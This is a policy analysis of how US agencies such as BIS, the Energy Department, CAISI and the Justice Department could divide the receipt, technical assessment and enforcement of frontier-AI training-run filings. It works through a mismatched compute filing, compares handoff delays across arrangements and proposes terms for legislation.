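The Energy Department comes first under all three weightings, but only the secrecy-first result is secure. With equal weights, it leads BIS by one point. Most of its technical score comes from its laboratories, whose scientists work for contractors. If a lawmaker counted only federal staff and cut that score from 3 to 1, BIS would lead 8 to 7. With secrecy first, Energy would still lead 14 to 12 if its secrecy score fell to 3, and BIS would move ahead only if that score fell to 2.

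When protection from politics comes first, a change of one point can put any of three candidates on top. Raising BIS from 1 to 2 gives it 13 and the lead. Its present score depends heavily on officials who may have left by the time a law takes effect, so a lawmaker who expects a more restrained Commerce secretary could reasonably make that change. Raising the independent agency from 2 to 3 moves it from third place to first, with 12. Before the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, the agency could fairly have had a 4, for a total of 15, so that ruling alone was enough to drop it from first place.

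CAISI, a new Commerce office and Homeland Security never rank first, and changing any of their scores by one point would not put them first. This result is more robust than the order of the top agencies.

Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a failing, which may be wrong here. An agency that understood every filing but punished nobody could get a middling total, though it would regulate poorly. If the four scores are multiplied instead, a zero on any of them makes the total zero. BIS then gets 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 12, Energy gets 3 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 12, a new Commerce office gets 2, and the others get 0. The tie reflects the choice fairly well, because BIS would be willing to fine a developer but could not judge its test results, while Energy would spot a false result but probably not fine anyone.

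### Three duties that different agencies could hold

Receiving filings means collecting them, protecting them and noticing when one is missing. Technical assessment means working out whether a filing is true and what it implies. Enforcement means compelling answers and punishing companies that hide information. BIS scores highest on enforcement, Energy scores highest on secrecy, and Energy and CAISI tie for the highest score on technical capacity.

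Several of the bills before Congress already divide the work, including the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act.

However, dividing the duties slows the work, gives more people access to secrets, and lets agencies blame one another. Tracing one problem through three arrangements gives an idea of how serious these drawbacks would be.

### Two filings that do not match

Suppose Congress has adopted the deadlines that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024), which gave companies 30 days to answer questions and seven to clarify an answer. On January 15 a developer gives notice of a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the usual threshold. The run will start on February 1, last 90 days and use a rented cluster in Ohio. The same day, the cluster's owner reports that it has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second.

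At a third of full speed, which is a realistic pace, the 100,000 chips in the filings would do about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of what the developer plans. Even at full speed they would reach only 7.8 × 10^26. The developer would need about 386,000 such chips at the realistic pace, so about 286,000 are missing from the filings.

The gap could have an innocent explanation. The developer may be renting a second cluster that it forgot to list, or the chips may be faster than the owner stated on its form. The developer may have counted operations in an unusual way, but that would probably explain only a factor of two, and the gap is nearly a factor of four. But the owner may also have hidden most of its chips, or there may be a large cluster that nobody has registered.

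BIS set no deadlines for its own work, so we assume that officials take a week to compare the filings and send questions, a week to read the answers, and a week to reach a finding after the last clarification. With the companies' 37 days, the total is 58 days, ending on March 14. We also assume that each handoff between agencies adds five days, because somebody has to approve the transfer, send the file and explain it to a new reader.

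#### All in one office

One office compares the filings, questions both companies and, with no handoffs, reaches its finding on March 14, when the run is 41 days old. If the law lets the office issue penalties, it can act the next day by demanding corrected filings, inspecting the building in Ohio or proposing a fine.

This arrangement needs the fewest legal permissions, but a drafter could easily miss one of them. The office has to use the owner's filing to question the developer, and each filing contains trade secrets, so the law should let officials use one company's information to question another without revealing its source. If officials have classified part of a filing, the analysts, the lawyers who prepare the penalty and the official who signs it all need clearances, but they can work on one network.

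A new office would also need its own approved form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a current approval number. According to the Federal Register, BIS planned to reuse the approval number that already covers its industrial surveys, so the first questions could go out sooner if reporting starts at BIS.

Among the introduced bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to putting the work in a single Commerce office, but it leaves fines to the Attorney General and the states. The secretary would also have to sign any order to stop a run. According to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a final emergency order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million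 a day.

Other lawmakers would go further and put all the duties in a new agency. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would oversee companies' compliance, manage federal testing and fund itself with fees from the companies it charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants an independent AI safety agency and mandatory breach reports, Crowell & Moring reports. Neither proposal is a bill yet.

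The main danger of a single office is that if its staff never compare the two filings, or compare them and don't follow up, nobody outside the office will know that 286,000 chips were missing. A single office could also do no better than the strongest candidate agency, and no candidate scores at least 2 on all four criteria.

#### Commerce receives, and testers assess

Suppose instead that a small Commerce office of clerks and lawyers receives the filings and CAISI assesses them. If the two keep separate files, the case changes hands six times:

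1. Commerce sends both filings to CAISI.
2. CAISI sends back the questions it wants Commerce to ask.
3. Commerce forwards the companies' answers.
4. CAISI sends back a request for clarification.
5. Commerce forwards the clarification.
6. CAISI sends Commerce its finding.

That adds 30 days, so the finding comes on April 13, 71 days into the run, with 19 days left. If CAISI's analysts can read everything in Commerce's system as it arrives, the three forwarding steps are no longer needed and the finding comes on March 29, 56 days into the run. CAISI's questions would still go through Commerce, because CAISI has no power to compel an answer.

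Commerce could avoid even those handoffs in this example. The mismatch concerns chips, which BIS's engineers understand, so BIS could question both companies itself and send CAISI only the questions about what the finished model can do. Labels like those IAPS proposed would let officials sort the questions the day a filing arrives.

This arrangement needs a clause that lets Commerce pass filings to the assessors. If the assessors work at a national laboratory, the clause has to cover contractors' employees as well as federal staff. Congress would also have to drop or amend the clause in H.R. 9363 that keeps CAISI's evidence from regulators. A laboratory scientist with a Q clearance can read a classified training plan, but if her finding is classified too, the Commerce lawyer who writes the penalty notice will need a clearance to read it.

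Leaving assessment to expert testers has support in both chambers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring. Cybersecurity Dive describes a provision that would require NIST and the Energy Department to build AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies. The Senate's printed version of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department arrange blind evaluations where feasible. If "blind" means that testers do not know whose model they are examining, this would help with the laboratories' conflicts of interest, though scientists might recognize a model they use every day.

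A shortage of testers would hurt this arrangement most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. It concludes that this requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry of evaluators built from scratch. A well-funded CAISI could handle that many companies, but its present budget is small.

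#### A separate body receives, and the Justice Department enforces

In this arrangement a small commission receives and assesses the filings but cannot punish. If it has its own analysts, it reaches a finding on March 14, as the single office does. It then refers the case to the Justice Department, which has the file by March 19, 46 days into the run. Prosecutors will probably need the commission's analysts to explain the chip arithmetic, and the request and reply add two more handoffs. By March 29 the department's lawyers can decide whether to sue. A lawsuit could easily outlast the run, although a judge could order the developer to answer questions much sooner.

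These dates make the commission look better than it should, because it would have few analysts and no secure rooms in its first two years. They also leave out the chance that Justice does nothing. The Megaspeed case is a warning, because it passed from Commerce to Justice partway through and outsiders still cannot say for certain which department was responsible for the delay.

The FTC has a partial answer to that problem. It must offer most civil penalty cases to the Justice Department, but it can sue in its own name if Justice has not acted within 45 days. Congress could give the commission the same power, but its members would then lose any protection from dismissal by the president that *Slaughter* may have left to purely investigative bodies. If Congress withheld the power, state attorneys general could bring some of the cases that Justice does not, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

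The law would have to let the commission refer cases and let prosecutors use the filings in court under a judge's protective order. Clearances would be harder to manage than under either of the other arrangements. The Justice Department has lawyers with clearances who handle espionage cases, but the Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs secrets in criminal trials, does not cover civil suits. A developer's lawyers would want to see the cluster owner's filing, and the judge would have to decide how much they could read.

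Jayapal's framework would help prosecutors more simply, by requiring executives to sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury. A prosecutor could then ask whether an executive knew the notice was false, without first having to win a dispute over a chip's speed.

### What the handoffs cost

| | One office | Commerce and CAISI, separate files | Commerce and CAISI, shared files | Separate body and Justice |
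|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs before a finding | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Date of the finding | March 14 | April 13 | March 29 | March 14 |
| Age of the 90-day run at the finding | 41 days | 71 days | 56 days | 41 days |
| Handoffs between the finding and a penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 3 |

Sharing files saves 15 days, as much as any other way of cutting three handoffs. The companies' periods, which total 37 days, are still the largest part of every column. If Congress wants answers before a run starts, it will gain more by shortening those periods, or by requiring notice 60 days ahead, than by debating which agencies hold the file.

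The earlier scores give a rough idea of how well two agencies would do the job together. When both hold the same secrets, a spy can attack the weaker one, so the pair should get the lower of their two secrecy scores. A president or secretary can stop the work at either agency, so the pair should also get the lower score for political protection. If BIS received the reports and handled enforcement while the national laboratories did the assessment, the pair would score 3 for technical capacity, 2 for secrecy, 3 for enforcement and 1 for political protection. The total is 9, the same as Energy alone, but the product is 18, against 12 for either agency alone. BIS with CAISI would score 3, 1, 3 and 1, for a total of 8 and a product of 9. On these scores the laboratories are the better partner, entirely because of secrecy. If CAISI's secrecy score rose from 1 to 2, the two pairs would score the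 same.

None of the divisions compared here would improve protection from political pressure, because BIS, CAISI and the laboratories all answer to cabinet secretaries, and the Attorney General also serves the president.

### Terms for a law that divides the work

The statute should name one official who is responsible for each case until it closes, even while another agency has the file. If the assessor and the enforcer disagree about whether 286,000 chips are missing, that official should decide by a fixed deadline and record the reasons. If the lead agency must consult others before it acts, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, the law should let it proceed after 24 hours without a reply, so that a slow agency cannot block it.

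Deadlines should bind the agencies as well as the companies. The receiving office could have 24 hours to give the assessors access to each filing, the same limit CIRCIA sets for agencies sharing cyber incident reports. The assessors would need their own deadline, perhaps five days for a first reading, and a faster route for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers 72 hours to tell the secretary about a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and government assessors should have no longer than that.

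Congress must also decide what happens when an agency misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act would let the developer go ahead, which makes sense for a review that delays a product. A reporting duty does not delay the training run, so a missed deadline should not excuse the developer from anything. The law could instead require the lead official to report the delay to the oversight committees, including its length in days and the agency responsible.

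The law needs a separate clause that provides for access to the filings and funds it. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would require a secure way to submit verifiers' reports and a process for protecting trade secrets. If several agencies share the duties, they also need one classified network that every assessor and enforcement lawyer can use, and each agency has to accept clearances granted by the others. Top Secret vetting can take eight months, so Congress should let agencies start it on the day the law passes, before they have written any rules. The assessors also need direct access to the companies. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Cantwell's framework would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents.

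The last term is a yearly review by someone outside the agencies involved. The FRONTIER Act would already have GAO report every year on the private verifiers and whether they are independent of the AI industry. Congress could expand that report to cover the government's own work. GAO could pick 20 closed files at random each year and trace each one from filing to response, as with the example above. If officials had mishandled one file in ten, the sample would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one mishandled file. GAO should send the public part of the report to the commerce committees and a classified annex to the intelligence committees. It should also check decisions about who has to report. The under secretary would have to review the compute threshold every two years and publish the reasons for raising it or leaving it alone, and GAO could test those reasons against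 the filings.

### Early signs that a division is failing

The first warning sign could appear before any company files. If the assessors lack working accounts on the shared network when the first notices arrive, the agencies will start emailing documents to one another and may never stop. Other signs should be visible in the lead official's records within a year.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
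| Assessors open filings more than five days after they arrive, on average over a quarter | Too few assessors, or a receiving office that holds filings back |
| Two agencies send a developer the same question | The agencies are keeping separate files |
| Most findings come after the training run has ended | Too many handoffs, or deadlines that companies can stretch |
| Justice neither sues nor refuses in writing within 45 days of a referral | Prosecutors do not regard the cases as theirs |
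| The agencies give Congress different counts of overdue filings | Nobody is acting as the lead |
| An acting official has led the work for more than six months | The president or the secretary does not want a strong lead |
| Assessors' findings become vaguer after a developer complains | Pressure on the assessors that the enforcer cannot see |

Congress would have trouble spotting the last of these from statistics. A reviewer would have to compare the assessors' drafts with the final versions, so the law should require both agencies to keep every draft.
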